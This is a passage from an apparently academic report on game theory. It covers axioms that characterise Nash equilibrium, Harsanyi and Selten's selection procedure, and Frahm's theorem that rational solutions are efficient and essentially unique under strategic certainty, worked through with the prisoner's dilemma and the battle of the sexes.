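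Dropping converse consistency, which requires the rule to add profiles, does not let a rule select only some of the Nash equilibria in a game. Norde, Potters and colleagues (1996), in *Equilibrium Selection and Consistency*, replaced it with non-emptiness, the requirement that the rule select something in every game. They proved that a rule that satisfies non-emptiness, one-person rationality and consistency must select all Nash equilibria and nothing else. The theorem holds for finite games with mixed strategies, and also for games with compact, convex strategy sets and continuous, concave payoffs.

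One half of the proof shows that any $s$ the rule selects is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose everyone except player $i$ commits to their part of $s$. By consistency, $s_i$ is a solution of the one-person game that remains, so by one-person rationality it maximises player $i$'s payoff. The same holds for every player.

The other half has to show that the rule selects every equilibrium. For any given equilibrium, the idea is to find a larger game in which it is the only equilibrium, and which reduces to the original game when the additional players commit. The rule must select something in the larger game, and by the first half it can select only that equilibrium. Consistency then requires the rule to select it in the original game too.

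In the battle of the sexes, adding one player is enough to do this for the concert. Player 3 guesses where player 2 will go, and gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. If player 3 guesses the concert, players 1 and 2 get their usual payoffs. If player 3 guesses football, player 1 gets the payoff he would get if player 2 had chosen the concert, and player 2 still gets the usual payoff.

| Payoffs of players 1 and 2 if player 3 guesses football | Left | Right |
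|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 3, 1 | 3, 2 |

Suppose player 2 chooses football with probability $q$ and player 3 guesses football with probability $g$. Player 1 then chooses as if player 2 will be at the football match with probability $(1-g)q$, and prefers football only if this probability is above ¾. If $q$ is above ½, player 3 guesses football for certain, so this probability is 0. If $q$ is ½ or less, it is at most ½. So in any equilibrium player 1 goes to the concert, player 2 goes too, and player 3 guesses correctly.

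This is the only equilibrium of the three-player game, even with mixed strategies, so the rule must select it. With player 3's guess fixed at the concert, the other two play the ordinary battle of the sexes, and consistency requires the rule to select the concert in that game. With the roles exchanged, the same argument requires it to select the football match, so no rule that satisfies the three axioms can select only one of the two.

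Peleg and Sudhölter (1997), in *An Axiomatization of Nash Equilibria in Economic Situations*, give a construction that works for any equilibrium $\hat{x}$, pure or mixed, in games with continuous, quasi-concave payoffs. They add a shadow $j'$ for each player $j$, who is rewarded for matching $j$'s strategy. The original players respond to each other as if player $j$ had chosen

$$x_j + \hat{x}_j - x_{j'},$$

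moved back into player $j$'s strategy set if it falls outside. When the shadows match, $x_j$ and $x_{j'}$ cancel, so everyone responds to $\hat{x}$. An extra term in the payoffs then makes $\hat{x}_i$ strictly best for player $i$, even if other strategies were equally good in the original game. When the shadows instead commit to $\hat{x}$, the terms $\hat{x}_j$ and $x_{j'}$ cancel, and the original game returns.

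### What efficient rules have to give up

The theorem also excludes rules that select only the best equilibrium. Suppose a third player joins Hi-Lo and guesses player 2's choice, getting 4 for correctly guessing High and 1 for correctly guessing Low. If the guess is High, player 1 is paid as if player 2 had chosen Low. Player 1 would prefer High only if player 2 chose it with probability above ⅓, but player 3 guesses High whenever that probability is above ⅕. Player 1 therefore always chooses Low, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose or guess Low. Fixing player 3's guess at Low gives the original Hi-Lo game, so consistency requires the rule to accept Low/Low there, even though High/High pays both players twice as much.

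A rule that selects Deny/Deny in the prisoner's dilemma fails more directly. Once player 2 has committed to denying, player 1 has a one-person decision in which confessing is better, so the rule must violate either consistency or one-person rationality.

One can keep both of these axioms and weak efficiency by giving up non-emptiness. Aumann's strong equilibrium (1959) requires that no group of players can change strategies together in a way that makes all its members better off. This includes the group of all players, so every strong equilibrium is weakly efficient. Strong equilibrium is also consistent, because a group that could gain in a reduced game could gain by the same change in the full game. But the prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium. Both suspects gain by switching together from Confess/Confess to Deny/Deny, and in every other cell a suspect who denies gains by confessing.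 The battle of the sexes has two strong equilibria, so uniqueness is not guaranteed even in games that have one.

### Averaging games instead of removing players

Consistency in this sense compares games with different numbers of players. Brandl and Brandt (2024), in *An axiomatic characterization of Nash equilibrium*, keep the players fixed and vary the payoffs and strategies. They also use the word "consistency", but for a different condition, which I will call coin-toss consistency:

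- Consequentialism: if two strategies of a player give everyone the same payoffs in all circumstances, the player may divide probability between them in any way, and deleting one of them changes nothing else.
- Coin-toss consistency: if a rule selects a profile in two games with the same strategies, it also selects it when a coin toss decides which game is played and the players must choose before the toss. The payoffs are then a weighted average of those in the two games.
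- Rationality: a strategy that is strictly better than all of a player's others, whatever the other players do, has positive probability.

Brandl and Brandt prove that if a rule selects something in every game and satisfies these axioms, it selects exactly the Nash equilibria. The rationality axiom is very weak, since it applies only to players with a dominant strategy and does not involve expected payoffs. Together with the other two axioms, however, it rules out any profile in which some player has a better reply. If a rule selected such a profile, one could duplicate strategies and average the resulting games until the better reply became dominant. The rule would still give that reply probability 0, which violates rationality.

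To show that the rule cannot leave out any equilibrium, they take an arbitrary equilibrium of a game and write the game as an average of games in which that equilibrium is the only one, apart from duplicate strategies. The rule must select it in each of these games, so by coin-toss consistency it must also select it in the average. These games serve the same purpose as the larger games in the theorem of Norde and colleagues, but require no additional players.

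Brandl and Brandt use an example to show that strong equilibrium violates coin-toss consistency, and the same example shows that a rule selecting all Pareto-efficient equilibria does too. In the first game, the payoffs are (4, 0) at Up/Left, (1, 1) at Down/Right, and (0, 0) elsewhere. The second game is the same except that the payoffs at Up/Left are (0, 4). Down/Right is an efficient equilibrium in both games, because moving to Up/Left would lower one player's payoff. But the average of the two games is Hi-Lo, with (2, 2) at Up/Left and (1, 1) at Down/Right, so the rule no longer selects Down/Right, although it did in both original games.

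This example also gives a reason to doubt the axiom. The players have opposed interests in each game, but before the toss each expects 2 from Up/Left and only 1 from Down/Right. Someone who values efficiency can reasonably say that the toss has removed the conflict that justified Down/Right.

The rule that maximises the total payoff is efficient, but it violates a different axiom in each of the two sets. Brandl and Brandt note that it satisfies consequentialism and coin-toss consistency but not rationality, since it prescribes denial for both suspects. It satisfies Peleg and Tijs's requirement of rationality in one-person games, where the total is just that person's payoff, but violates their consistency axiom because players who commit no longer count towards the total.

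Some coherence requirements allow selection. For example, *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) requires that when people play two unrelated games at the same time, combining a solution of each gives a solution of the two together. The paper notes that its axioms allow refinements such as trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which requires each strategy to remain a best response when the other players make certain small mistakes. Trembling-hand perfection excludes Down/Right in the win-win game, whereas the axioms of Brandl and Brandt require a rule to include it.

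Correlated strategies do not restore uniqueness. Brandl (2026), in *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, finds that Nash equilibrium and correlated equilibrium both satisfy adapted versions of the 2024 axioms. To single out correlated equilibrium, Brandl strengthens rationality so that dominated strategies are never recommended, and adds continuity and convexity. Convexity means that if a rule allows two ways of generating recommendations, it also allows any lottery between them. A rule that allows both the football match and the concert must therefore also allow a coin toss between them, whatever the coin's bias.

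### Harsanyi and Selten's procedure

Harsanyi and Selten wanted their choice of a single equilibrium to depend only on the game's mathematical structure. This implies equal treatment of the players in a symmetric game, because nothing in its structure distinguishes them. In their procedure, which van Damme describes in detail, they first assume that players make every possible mistake with a small probability. They then separately solve any part of the game in which outsiders do not affect the players' incentives, remove inferior strategies and merge equivalent ones.

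What remains usually has several candidate equilibria. The procedure compares them by payoff dominance first and risk dominance second, and eliminates the weaker ones. If it cannot separate the last candidates, it replaces them with a compromise, which it finds by the tracing procedure. The players start from a common preliminary belief $p$ about what everyone will do. At stage $t$, player $i$ chooses as if the payoff were

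$$t\,u_i(s) + (1-t)\,u_i(s_i, p_{-i}).$$

At $t = 0$, each player responds to the preliminary belief. As $t$ rises to 1, the others' actual plans replace this belief, and the plans adjust until they form an equilibrium of the original game.

In the battle of the sexes, the candidates are the football match and the concert. Neither payoff-dominates the other, and neither risk-dominates the other, because the product of the losses from deviating alone is 3 at both. The procedure therefore starts tracing from their average, in which each player is equally likely to choose either event.

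Given this belief, player 1 expects 2 from the concert and 1 from football, and so plans to go to the concert. Player 2 plans to go to the football match for the same reason. At stage $t$, player 1 expects $2 - t$ from the concert and $1 + t$ from football, and so becomes willing to switch at $t = \tfrac12$. Player 2 becomes willing to switch at the same stage. If only player 1 switched, both players would end up at the football match, and if only player 2 switched, both would end up at the concert.

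Harsanyi and Selten resolve such ties by adding a small penalty for giving any strategy a probability close to zero, which leaves a single path. Since the game and the starting belief treat the players alike, so does this path. After $t = \tfrac12$, each player chooses their favourite event with probability

$$\frac{1 + 2t}{4t},$$

which falls from 1 to ¾ as $t$ reaches 1. The result is the mixed equilibrium, with 1.5 for each player. A procedure that ranks payoff dominance first has ended at an equilibrium that is worse for both players than either candidate it started with.

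The procedure satisfies non-emptiness and one-person maximisation, so by the theorem of Norde and colleagues it must violate consistency. In the three-player game above, for example, the procedure must select the concert because it is the only equilibrium, but once player 3 has committed, it selects the mixed equilibrium for the other two. The procedure also violates consequentialism. Van Damme points out that duplicating a strategy can change the result, because each copy adds its own probability of a mistake.

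### Does consistency ask too much?

Peleg and Sudhölter explain consistency by imagining that some players announce their strategies from a solution profile and leave. The remaining players should then have no need to revise their plans. This argument is persuasive for people who already expect each other to be at the concert. Two people who face the same payoffs without that history have no such expectation, but a rule that uses only the payoff table must treat both pairs alike.

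A defender of selection can therefore reply that consistency carries an outcome over to a game where the reason for it no longer applies. In the three-player game, player 1 had a reason to go to the concert because player 3's guess affected player 1's incentives, but that reason is absent from the battle of the sexes. Harsanyi and Selten accept a narrower form of consistency, which applies only to groups whose incentives do not depend on what outsiders do. Players 1 and 2 are not such a group, so this condition does not require a rule to select the concert in the battle of the sexes.

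This seems a good reply to the claim that selection is incoherent, but ignoring history has its own drawbacks. Van Damme discusses a battle of the sexes in which player 1 can first take a sure payoff instead of playing, set here at 2.5 to suit this report's payoffs. Player 1 could never get that much at the football match, so if player 1 declines it, player 2 has reason to expect player 1 at the concert. If player 2 had the same option, declining it would give player 1 reason to expect player 2 at the football match. Harsanyi and Selten's theory rules out both inferences, because it prescribes the mixed equilibrium whatever happened before. Under their theory, player 1 takes the 2.5, and if player 1 declines it, player 2 must treat this as a mistake.

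Van Damme regards both approaches as coherent but incompatible. A theory that lets context matter has to allow several solutions to the same payoff table. Some theorists accept this and select sets of profiles instead of single profiles. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) assigns each game a collection of closed, connected sets of equilibria. In *The consistency principle for set-valued solutions*, Dufwenberg, Norde and Reijnierse extend consistency to rules that select a list of strategies for each player and allow every combination of them. They find that these rules have desirable properties that rules selecting single profiles lack.

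The table lists the main choices. "Existence" means that the rule selects something in every finite game, and "consistency" is the condition of Peleg and Tijs. Efficiency is judged against all outcomes of the game unless stated otherwise.

| Solution concept | What it keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| All Nash equilibria | Existence, best response, consistency | Efficiency, uniqueness |
| Harsanyi and Selten's procedure | Existence, best response, uniqueness, equal treatment | Consistency, efficiency |
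| Equilibria that no other equilibrium Pareto-dominates | Existence, best response, efficiency among equilibria | Consistency, uniqueness, efficiency among all outcomes |
| Strong equilibrium | Best response, consistency, weak efficiency | Existence, uniqueness |
| Correlated equilibrium | Existence, best response to each signal | Independent choice, efficiency, uniqueness |
| Highest total payoff | Existence, efficiency, equal treatment | Best response, consistency, uniqueness |
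| Highest payoff for player 1, then player 2, and so on | Existence, efficiency, uniqueness | Best response, consistency, equal treatment |

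## How do both properties follow when players know each other's responses?

The rules in that table that keep best response all test a profile by letting one player change strategy while the others keep theirs. Frahm rejects this test for players who know how the others would respond, because such players cannot change strategy alone. Each should therefore compare only the profiles that can come about. Efficiency and essential uniqueness then follow in a few lines. The harder part is the assumptions that determine which profiles can come about.

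### Savage's picture of choice

The argument starts from the theory of individual choice in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). A decision-maker picks an act without knowing the state of the world. An act is a function $s$ that assigns a consequence $s(\omega)$ to every state $\omega$. The decision-maker has a subjective probability for each event and a utility for each consequence, and chooses an act with the highest expected utility.

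In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and ruins the other five if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first avoids that risk but leaves a saucer to wash. The cook does not know which state the egg is in but knows what each act leads to in each state. If the cook were also unsure whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette, Savage would split the rotten state into two, one in which it would and one in which it wouldn't. He would keep splitting states until every act had a definite consequence in every state.

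Frahm identifies two conditions in this picture. The decision-maker has exactly one conjecture about what each act would lead to in each state, and that conjecture is correct. The difference between being sure and being right matters little when the conjectures are about eggs, but a great deal when they are about what other people will choose.

### Other players in the place of nature

Aumann applied Savage's model to games in his 1987 article on correlated equilibrium. Each player treats the others as part of nature, and a strategy assigns an action to every state, with the same action in states the player can't tell apart. In the bridge game, the state is the mediator's draw, and "do what the mediator says" is a strategy. A driver can know that the other driver follows this strategy without knowing whether the other was told to wait or to go.

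Aumann wrote that players do not in general know how the others are playing. Frahm replies that players in the model must still act as if they knew each other's strategies. In Savage's theory, someone who learns the state can work out the consequence of any act. A driver's payoff depends on what both drivers do, so a driver who knew the mediator's draw but not the other driver's strategy could not work out that payoff.

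Unlike the egg, which is good or rotten whatever the cook does with it, player 2 is also making a choice and regards player 1's strategy as part of nature. To compare two strategies, player 1 needs to know what player 2 would do in each case. Frahm represents this with a response function $f_i$, where the others choose the strategies $f_i(s_i)$ if player $i$ chooses $s_i$. The function only records which choices go together. The word "response" does not imply that anyone moves second, because a normal-form game has no order of moves.

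Two assumptions about these functions are at the centre of the paper.

- Strategic certainty, abbreviated SAV: for every strategy that player $i$ could choose, player $i$ has exactly one conjecture about the others' strategies, and it is correct.
- FIX: player $i$'s conjecture about the others is the same whichever strategy player $i$ chooses, so $f_i(s_i) = f_i(t_i)$ for any two strategies $s_i$ and $t_i$.

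FIX is strategic independence from one player's point of view. The definition of Nash equilibrium relies on FIX because $s_{-i}^*$ stays the same when $u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*)$ is compared with $u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*)$.

Strategic certainty requires more than a correct belief about what the other players will choose. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, illustrates the difference with a shell game, in which someone hides a ball under one of three shells. A guesser who is convinced that the ball is on the left may be right, but would still have said left if the ball had been in the middle. A guesser who knows where the ball is would have named the correct shell wherever it was. Strategic certainty requires this kind of knowledge about the other players' choices, including choices they never make.

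### Why certainty and independence conflict

Suppose both assumptions hold in the prisoner's dilemma. By FIX, player 2 has the same conjecture about player 1 whatever player 2 does. Suppose the conjecture is that player 1 plays Confess.

Now suppose player 1 chooses Deny, and call player 2's choice in that case $y$. By strategic certainty, player 2 correctly foresees what player 1 does when player 2 chooses $y$, so player 2 must expect Deny. But by FIX, player 2 expects Confess, which is a contradiction. If the fixed conjecture had been Deny, letting player 1 choose Confess would give the same contradiction. The argument does not depend on the payoffs, and it works in any game where player 1 has at least two strategies.

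One could avoid the contradiction by assuming that player 1 cannot choose Deny. Frahm objects that a player with only one possible choice has nothing to decide, which leaves the notion of rational choice empty. So the players must be free to choose any of their strategies, and under strategic certainty at least one of the assumptions behind Nash equilibrium must be dropped. In Frahm's words, "strategic independence requires strategic uncertainty".

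The conclusion also affects correlated equilibrium. A driver told to wait checks whether going would be better, assuming the other driver still follows the mediator. If both drivers know each other's strategies in Frahm's sense, this check is a mistake, because if one driver adopted a different rule, the other would too.

The argument depends on applying player 2's foresight to a situation that player 1 only imagines. A defender of Nash equilibrium can accept that both suspects correctly foresee Confess/Confess and still hold that player 2 would have been wrong if player 1 had denied. Aumann and Brandenburger's two-player theorem needs no more foresight than this. Independence is compatible with being right about what others actually do. It leads to a contradiction only when foresight must stay correct in every hypothetical case, and the main objection to Frahm's premise is that rational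 players need not have such foresight.

### Responses that mirror each other

Even without FIX, strategic certainty restricts the response functions. For two players, let $f(x)$ be player 2's choice when player 1 chooses $x$, and let $g(y)$ be player 1's choice when player 2 chooses $y$.

If player 1 chooses $x$, player 2 chooses $f(x)$. And if player 2 chooses $f(x)$, player 1 chooses $g(f(x))$. Both statements describe the same situation, so

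$$g(f(x)) = x \quad \text{for every strategy } x \text{ of player 1}.$$

It follows that player 2 responds differently to different strategies of player 1. If $f(x) = f(x')$, then $x = g(f(x)) = g(f(x')) = x'$. Similarly, starting from player 2's side, $f(g(y)) = y$ for every $y$, so every strategy of player 2 is the response to some strategy of player 1. The two response functions are therefore inverses of each other. Both give the same list of pairs, in which every strategy of either player appears exactly once.

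In a finite game, the players must therefore have the same number of strategies, because otherwise the strategies could not be paired off. If each player has $k$ strategies, there are $k!$ ways to pair them, which gives two ways for two strategies and six for three. If player 1 has two strategies and player 2 has three, no response functions satisfy strategic certainty as long as both players are free to choose any of their strategies.

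With more players, Frahm obtains what the paper calls coherence, which means that if one player's strategy changes, every other player's strategy changes too. Formally, if $s$ and $t$ are different profiles that can occur, then $s_i \ne t_i$ for every player $i$. To see why, suppose some player $i$ used the same strategy in both. Strategic certainty gives player $i$ a single conjecture for that strategy, and the conjecture is correct, so the others would also use the same strategies in both. Then $s$ and $t$ would be the same profile.

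Coherence concerns strategies, which may differ from actions. When players receive signals, a strategy specifies an action for every signal, so two different strategies may prescribe the same action after the signal that actually arrives. One player can therefore change strategy without changing what anyone visibly does. Strategies that differ only in states to which the players assign probability zero count as the same.

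### The set of profiles that can occur

The available set $S$ contains the profiles that can occur under strategic certainty, given the players' response functions. With two players it is

$$S = \{(x, f(x)) : x \text{ is a strategy of player 1}\}.$$

Player 2 could describe the same set as the pairs $(g(y), y)$. Going through either player's strategies lists each profile in $S$ once. The set is usually a small part of the table. If three players have ten strategies each, $S$ contains ten of the table's 1,000 profiles.

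A player who knows the responses maximises over this set. Frahm compares this to maximising $\phi(x, y)$ when $y = f(x)$. The correct method is to maximise $\phi(x, f(x))$, since holding $y$ constant while varying $x$ would give the wrong answer.

In the investment game of Gill and colleagues, investing in the last round lost a player a net 5 points when the other's decision was held fixed. If instead each player invests exactly when the other does, each spends 15 points and gains 10 from each of the two investments. Each player then does 5 points better by investing, while still caring only about their own payoff.

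A profile $s^*$ in $S$ is a rational solution if

$$E_i[u_i(s^*)] \ge E_i[u_i(s)] \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every profile } s \in S.$$

Here $E_i$ is the expected value under player $i$'s own probabilities, which may differ from the other players'. The condition is severe because the same profile must be the best available one for each player, which is stronger than requiring that no other available profile be better for everyone.

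The definition applies to whole strategies, which cover every signal a player might receive, rather than to single actions. Frahm explains why with a fable. An omniscient being tosses a coin. On heads, it appears as an angel and pays a fortune to someone who chooses an honest life, but only if that person would also have chosen honesty on tails. On tails, it appears as a demon and pays someone who chooses dishonesty, but only if that person would also have chosen dishonesty on heads.

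A person cannot optimise the choices after heads and after tails separately, because the value of a choice after heads depends on what they would have done after tails. Honesty looks best after heads and dishonesty looks best after tails when each case is considered alone, but someone who follows this plan never gets anything. Being honest in both cases, or dishonest in both, wins the fortune half the time.

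Frahm argues that this happens in every game with imperfect information when players know each other's strategies. Player 2 responds to player 1's entire strategy, including the parts for signals that player 1 doesn't receive. Choosing the best strategy beforehand then no longer agrees with Bayesian rationality in the usual sense, which requires the best action after each signal. Frahm drops this requirement and still has players choose the best strategy beforehand.

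### The theorem and its proof

Frahm's theorem states that every rational solution is Pareto efficient in $S$ and that the set of rational solutions is essentially unique. We write $U_i(s)$ for $E_i[u_i(s)]$.

To prove efficiency, suppose that a rational solution $s^*$ is not efficient in $S$. Then $S$ contains a profile $s$ with $U_i(s) \ge U_i(s^*)$ for every player $i$ and $U_j(s) > U_j(s^*)$ for at least one player $j$. But $s^*$ is a rational solution and $s$ belongs to $S$, so $U_j(s^*) \ge U_j(s)$, which contradicts the strict inequality. Hence $s^*$ is efficient in $S$.

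For uniqueness, let $s$ and $t$ both be rational solutions, and take any player $i$. Because $s$ is a rational solution and $t$ belongs to $S$,

$$U_i(s) \ge U_i(t).$$

Because $t$ is a rational solution and $s$ belongs to $S$,

$$U_i(t) \ge U_i(s).$$

So $U_i(s) = U_i(t)$. The same holds for every player, which is what essential uniqueness means.

This proof uses only the fact that all players maximise over the same set, without mentioning response functions, coherence, or strategies. If friends are choosing a film from a list and one film is everybody's favourite, nobody can propose an improvement. If two films tie as everybody's favourite, each person is equally happy with either. The same reasoning applies to $S$, whether it is finite or infinite and for any number of players, provided that a rational solution exists.

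It also shows why Nash equilibrium has neither property in general. At Confess/Confess, player 1 compares the equilibrium only with Deny/Confess, and player 2 compares it only with Confess/Deny. Each prefers Confess/Confess, but neither compares it with Deny/Deny. In the battle of the sexes, when both players are at the football match, player 1 compares this with going to the concert alone, but not with going there with player 2. Two equilibria can therefore give different payoffs without either player having rejected the better one.

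So the theorem follows almost immediately, and its interest depends on how $S is derived. A rational solution is more than efficient, because it gives every player the highest payoff that any available profile offers them. The claim that needs defending is that self-interested players all face the same set of profiles, and that this set contains a profile they all like best.

In Frahm's account, a rational player $i$ chooses the strategy $s_i$ that maximises $U_i(s_i, f_i(s_i))$. As $s_i$ varies, the profile $(s_i, f_i(s_i))$ ranges over all of $S$. If every player chooses this way and their conjectures are correct, the resulting profile is the best in $S$ for each of them, so it is a rational solution by definition. So if $S$ has no rational solution, the players cannot all be rational under those response functions.

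### The prisoners and their lawyer

In Frahm's main example, the two prisoners sit together with their lawyer, who will announce their testimonies in court. The lawyer asks each prisoner to choose, and each can see the other's choice. This setup is meant to ensure strategic certainty. With two strategies each, there are two possible pairings.

| Responses | Available profiles | Payoffs | Rational solution |
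|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Deny/Deny and Confess/Confess | (−1, −1) and (−4, −4) | Deny/Deny |
| Opposite | Deny/Confess and Confess/Deny | (−5, 0) and (0, −5) | None |

With matching responses, each prisoner denies exactly when the other does, so they either both deny and serve one year or both confess and serve four. Both prefer one year, so Deny/Deny is the rational solution, although it is not a Nash equilibrium. Neither prisoner can be the only one to confess, because if one switched to confessing, the other would have switched too.

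With opposite responses, player 1 does best at Confess/Deny and player 2 at Deny/Confess, so no available profile is best for both. Both profiles are Pareto efficient within the available set, which shows that an efficient profile need not be a rational solution.

The earlier formula for player 1's payoff in terms of confessions, $-1 + c_1 - 4c_2$, makes the effect of the lawyer visible. With matching responses, $c_2 = c_1$ and the payoff becomes

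$$-1 - 3c_1,$$

so confessing costs player 1 three years. With opposite responses, $c_2 = 1 - c_1$ and the payoff is $-5 + 5c_1$, so confessing saves five. The harm that each confession does to the other prisoner now comes back to the person who confesses, or fails to, depending on the pairing.

Frahm deduces the matching responses, also known as tit for tat, from the premises. Strategic certainty leaves two pairings, matching and opposite, and the rationality of both prisoners excludes the opposite one. The deduction does not require the prisoners to care about each other. Frahm also maintains that whether they have a binding agreement is of secondary importance.

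The lawyer story, however, is less conclusive than the mathematics. In Frahm's account of how the conversation might go, one prisoner proposes to deny, the other replies with a confession, and the first then switches to confessing as well. Neither accepts being the only one to deny, so the best they can do is match each other. This is plausible if each can revise their choice until both are satisfied with what the lawyer will announce. If one prisoner could insist on confessing, or change their testimony at the last moment, seeing the other's current choice would not be enough. The example works because the procedure in effect gives each prisoner a veto over the outcome in which they alone deny.

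### When the prisoners cannot check

In the usual version of the story, the police keep the prisoners in separate cells, so neither can verify what the other will say in court. Frahm treats this as a case of strategic uncertainty. Each prisoner may have a firm opinion about what the other will say, but that opinion would not change if the other chose differently, so each can reasonably hold the other's choice fixed.

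When the other prisoner's choice is fixed, confessing always saves a year, so both confess. Frahm's theory therefore allows mutual denial with the lawyer and mutual confession without one, even though the payoffs are the same and the prisoners are self-interested in both cases.

Talking does not change this conclusion, because player 2 cannot check whether player 1 will keep a promise. Player 1 may promise to deny, convince player 2, and then confess, much as most senders broke their promises in Charness's prisoner's dilemma.

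Uncertainty permits independence without requiring it. Let $p_D$ be the probability that player 1 assigns to player 2's denial if player 1 denies, and $p_C$ the probability if player 1 confesses. Player 1 then expects $-5 + 4p_D$ from denying and $-4 + 4p_C$ from confessing, so denying is better when

$$-5 + 4p_D > -4 + 4p_C, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p_D - p_C > \tfrac14.$$

A prisoner in a separate cell who believed in a strong enough link would deny. Frahm agrees that both prisoners would deny in the extreme case where each wrongly believes that the other can respond and will play tit for tat. But Frahm finds it implausible that a prisoner would believe this while thinking the other is rational and knowing that the other cannot observe anything.

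Frahm writes that in most real conflicts the players cannot know each other's strategies. By that account, strategic certainty, which the theorem assumes, is a special case, and the usual assumption of independence is often reasonable.

### How the claim changed

Frahm posted the first version of the paper in 2015 and the final version in 2016, although the final text is dated 2018. In the first version, Frahm claimed that the solutions of every non-cooperative game are efficient and unique. In the final version, the claim holds only under strategic certainty. Without this restriction, the theory could not make sense of the prisoners in separate cells, who cannot observe each other and have no evident reason to expect matching choices.

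An earlier draft based the boundary on the players' probabilities instead. In that draft, Frahm called a game coherent if the players agree about which events have probability zero, and incoherent if each player gives probability 1 to an event that the others consider impossible. Two states are enough for the separate cells. Player 1 is certain of state 1 and acts on that belief, while player 2 is certain of state 2. Player 1's strategy can then prescribe Confess in state 1 and Deny in state 2, so player 1 confesses while player 2 is certain that player 1 will deny.

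The device captures mistaken conviction, but it makes independence depend on an extreme disagreement about the world. Any two players with a common prior would be in a coherent game and unable to choose independently, even in separate cells. Strategic certainty is a more natural boundary, because it concerns only what players know about each other's choices.

In *Cognizance vs. Ignorance* (October 2016), Frahm also dropped the requirement that the response functions be inverses of each other. They can even be inconsistent, so that no profile satisfies both, as when player 2 copies player 1 while player 1 does the opposite of player 2. They can also be constant. If each prisoner decides to confess whatever the other does, Confess/Confess counts as a rational solution even with the lawyer present.

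The proof of uniqueness still works after this change. Each player now has their own list of profiles, but any rational solution must be on everybody's list, so every player can still compare two rational solutions, and the two must give the same payoffs. Efficiency no longer holds in the same form, because the paper measures it against all the profiles in the game, and Confess/Confess is rational but inefficient by that measure.

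Frahm responds by accepting only response functions that lead to a rational and efficient solution, arguing that the players are collectively as well as individually rational. This again gives Deny/Deny for the lawyer's clients. But it makes efficiency a requirement again, close to what Roth called collective rationality, whereas the earlier paper had derived efficiency from individual maximisation over a common set.

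The same working paper gives an example of one-sided knowledge. Mary and Joe want to have dinner together, but Mary prefers a trattoria and Joe prefers a sports bar. Mary has to book a table and cannot reach Joe, but she expects him to call the restaurants to find out where she booked. She therefore compares meeting at the trattoria with meeting at the bar, and books the trattoria. Joe calls, learns where she will be, and does best to join her. His choice depends on hers but not the reverse, so the strict coherence of the earlier paper fails. The players still know enough to settle a conflict that the payoffs alone would leave open.

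Frahm (2019) developed the approach into a book. The second edition, *Rational Choice and Strategic Conflict* (2026), distinguishes static, dynamic and coherent games. In coherent games, which the publisher's description presents as new to game theory, all players know what the others are going to do. Frahm thus now defines coherent games by the players' knowledge of each other instead of by their priors. The 2016 theorem also requires each player to know how the others would have responded to every strategy that player could have chosen.

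## What does Frahm's theorem leave undecided?

If the players know each other's responses in Frahm's sense, any rational solution is efficient in the available set, and all rational solutions give the same payoffs. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a rational solution exists. It also takes the response rule as given. This rule is the pairing of strategies that the players' response functions describe, and much of what happens in a game depends on it.

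### A favourite that everyone shares

A rational solution is a profile in the available set $S$ that gives every player the highest payoff that player gets anywhere in $S$. One therefore exists exactly when a single profile in $S$ is best for all the players. Babichenko (2014), in *Axiomatic Approach to Solutions of Games*, calls a profile that is best for everyone in the whole table a "simultaneous maximizer". Frahm's definition requires the profile to be best only within the smaller set $S$.

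The players must already agree on the best available profile, though they may rank the others differently. If two players have $k$ strategies each and we draw all the payoffs independently at random, they have the same favourite among the $k$ available profiles with probability $1/k$. For three players the probability is $1/k^2$.

Frahm infers from the players' rationality that only response rules with a rational solution are possible. This reasoning is how the lawyer's clients got from two pairings to one. The inference is valid as a conditional. Like Nash's indirect argument, it assumes that there is a solution and derives what that solution must look like, but it can't establish that the players of a particular game satisfy the assumption.

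In two-by-two games, the inference often fails to leave exactly one rule. The two pairings use different cells, so if the players' rankings are random, they agree on a favourite in each pairing with probability ½, independently of the other pairing. Exactly one pairing therefore has a rational solution in half of these games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Both do in a quarter, and neither does in a quarter.

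In one game from that last quarter, player 1 can take a dollar from player 2 or leave it, and player 2 can give player 1 two dollars or keep them.

| Take-and-give game | Give | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Take | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| Leave | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

In ordinary game theory, Take/Keep is the only equilibrium of this game, because taking is always better for player 1 and keeping is always better for player 2. Under strategic certainty, one pairing makes Take/Give and Leave/Keep available, and the other makes Take/Keep and Leave/Give available. In both cases, the players prefer opposite outcomes.

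Randomising doesn't help. Since player 2 must be free to choose Give, some available profile gives player 1 at least 2. Player 2 must also be free to choose Keep, so in some available profile player 2 loses at most 1. A rational solution would have to meet both conditions, which is impossible because player 2 loses whatever player 1 gains. The same argument applies to shared signals if the players have a common prior.

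So if Frahm's inference is right, two rational people with these payoffs cannot know each other's responses. That is strange, because in the story of the lawyer the knowledge came from the seating arrangement. If these two players shared an office and each could see what the other chose, it is hard to see how changing the payoffs could stop them from seeing this. It seems more reasonable to drop the requirement that every strategy has its own response. If responses may be constant, player 1 can take and player 2 can keep, whatever the other does, so the obvious answer is again a solution.

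### Efficient among the available profiles

Even when a rational solution exists, its efficiency is relative to $S$. The table shows how much this matters in three games from earlier in the report, listing both pairings for each game in pure strategies.

| Game | Pairing | Available payoffs | Rational solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Up with Left, Down with Right | (1, 1) and (0, 0) | Up/Left |
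| Win-win | Up with Right, Down with Left | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | Both profiles |
| Battle of the sexes | Up with Left, Down with Right | (2, 3) and (3, 2) | None |
| Battle of the sexes | Up with Right, Down with Left | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | Down/Left |
| Matching pennies | Up with Left, Down with Right | (1, −1) and (1, −1) | Both profiles |
| Matching pennies | Up with Right, Down with Left | (−1, 1) and (−1, 1) | Both profiles |

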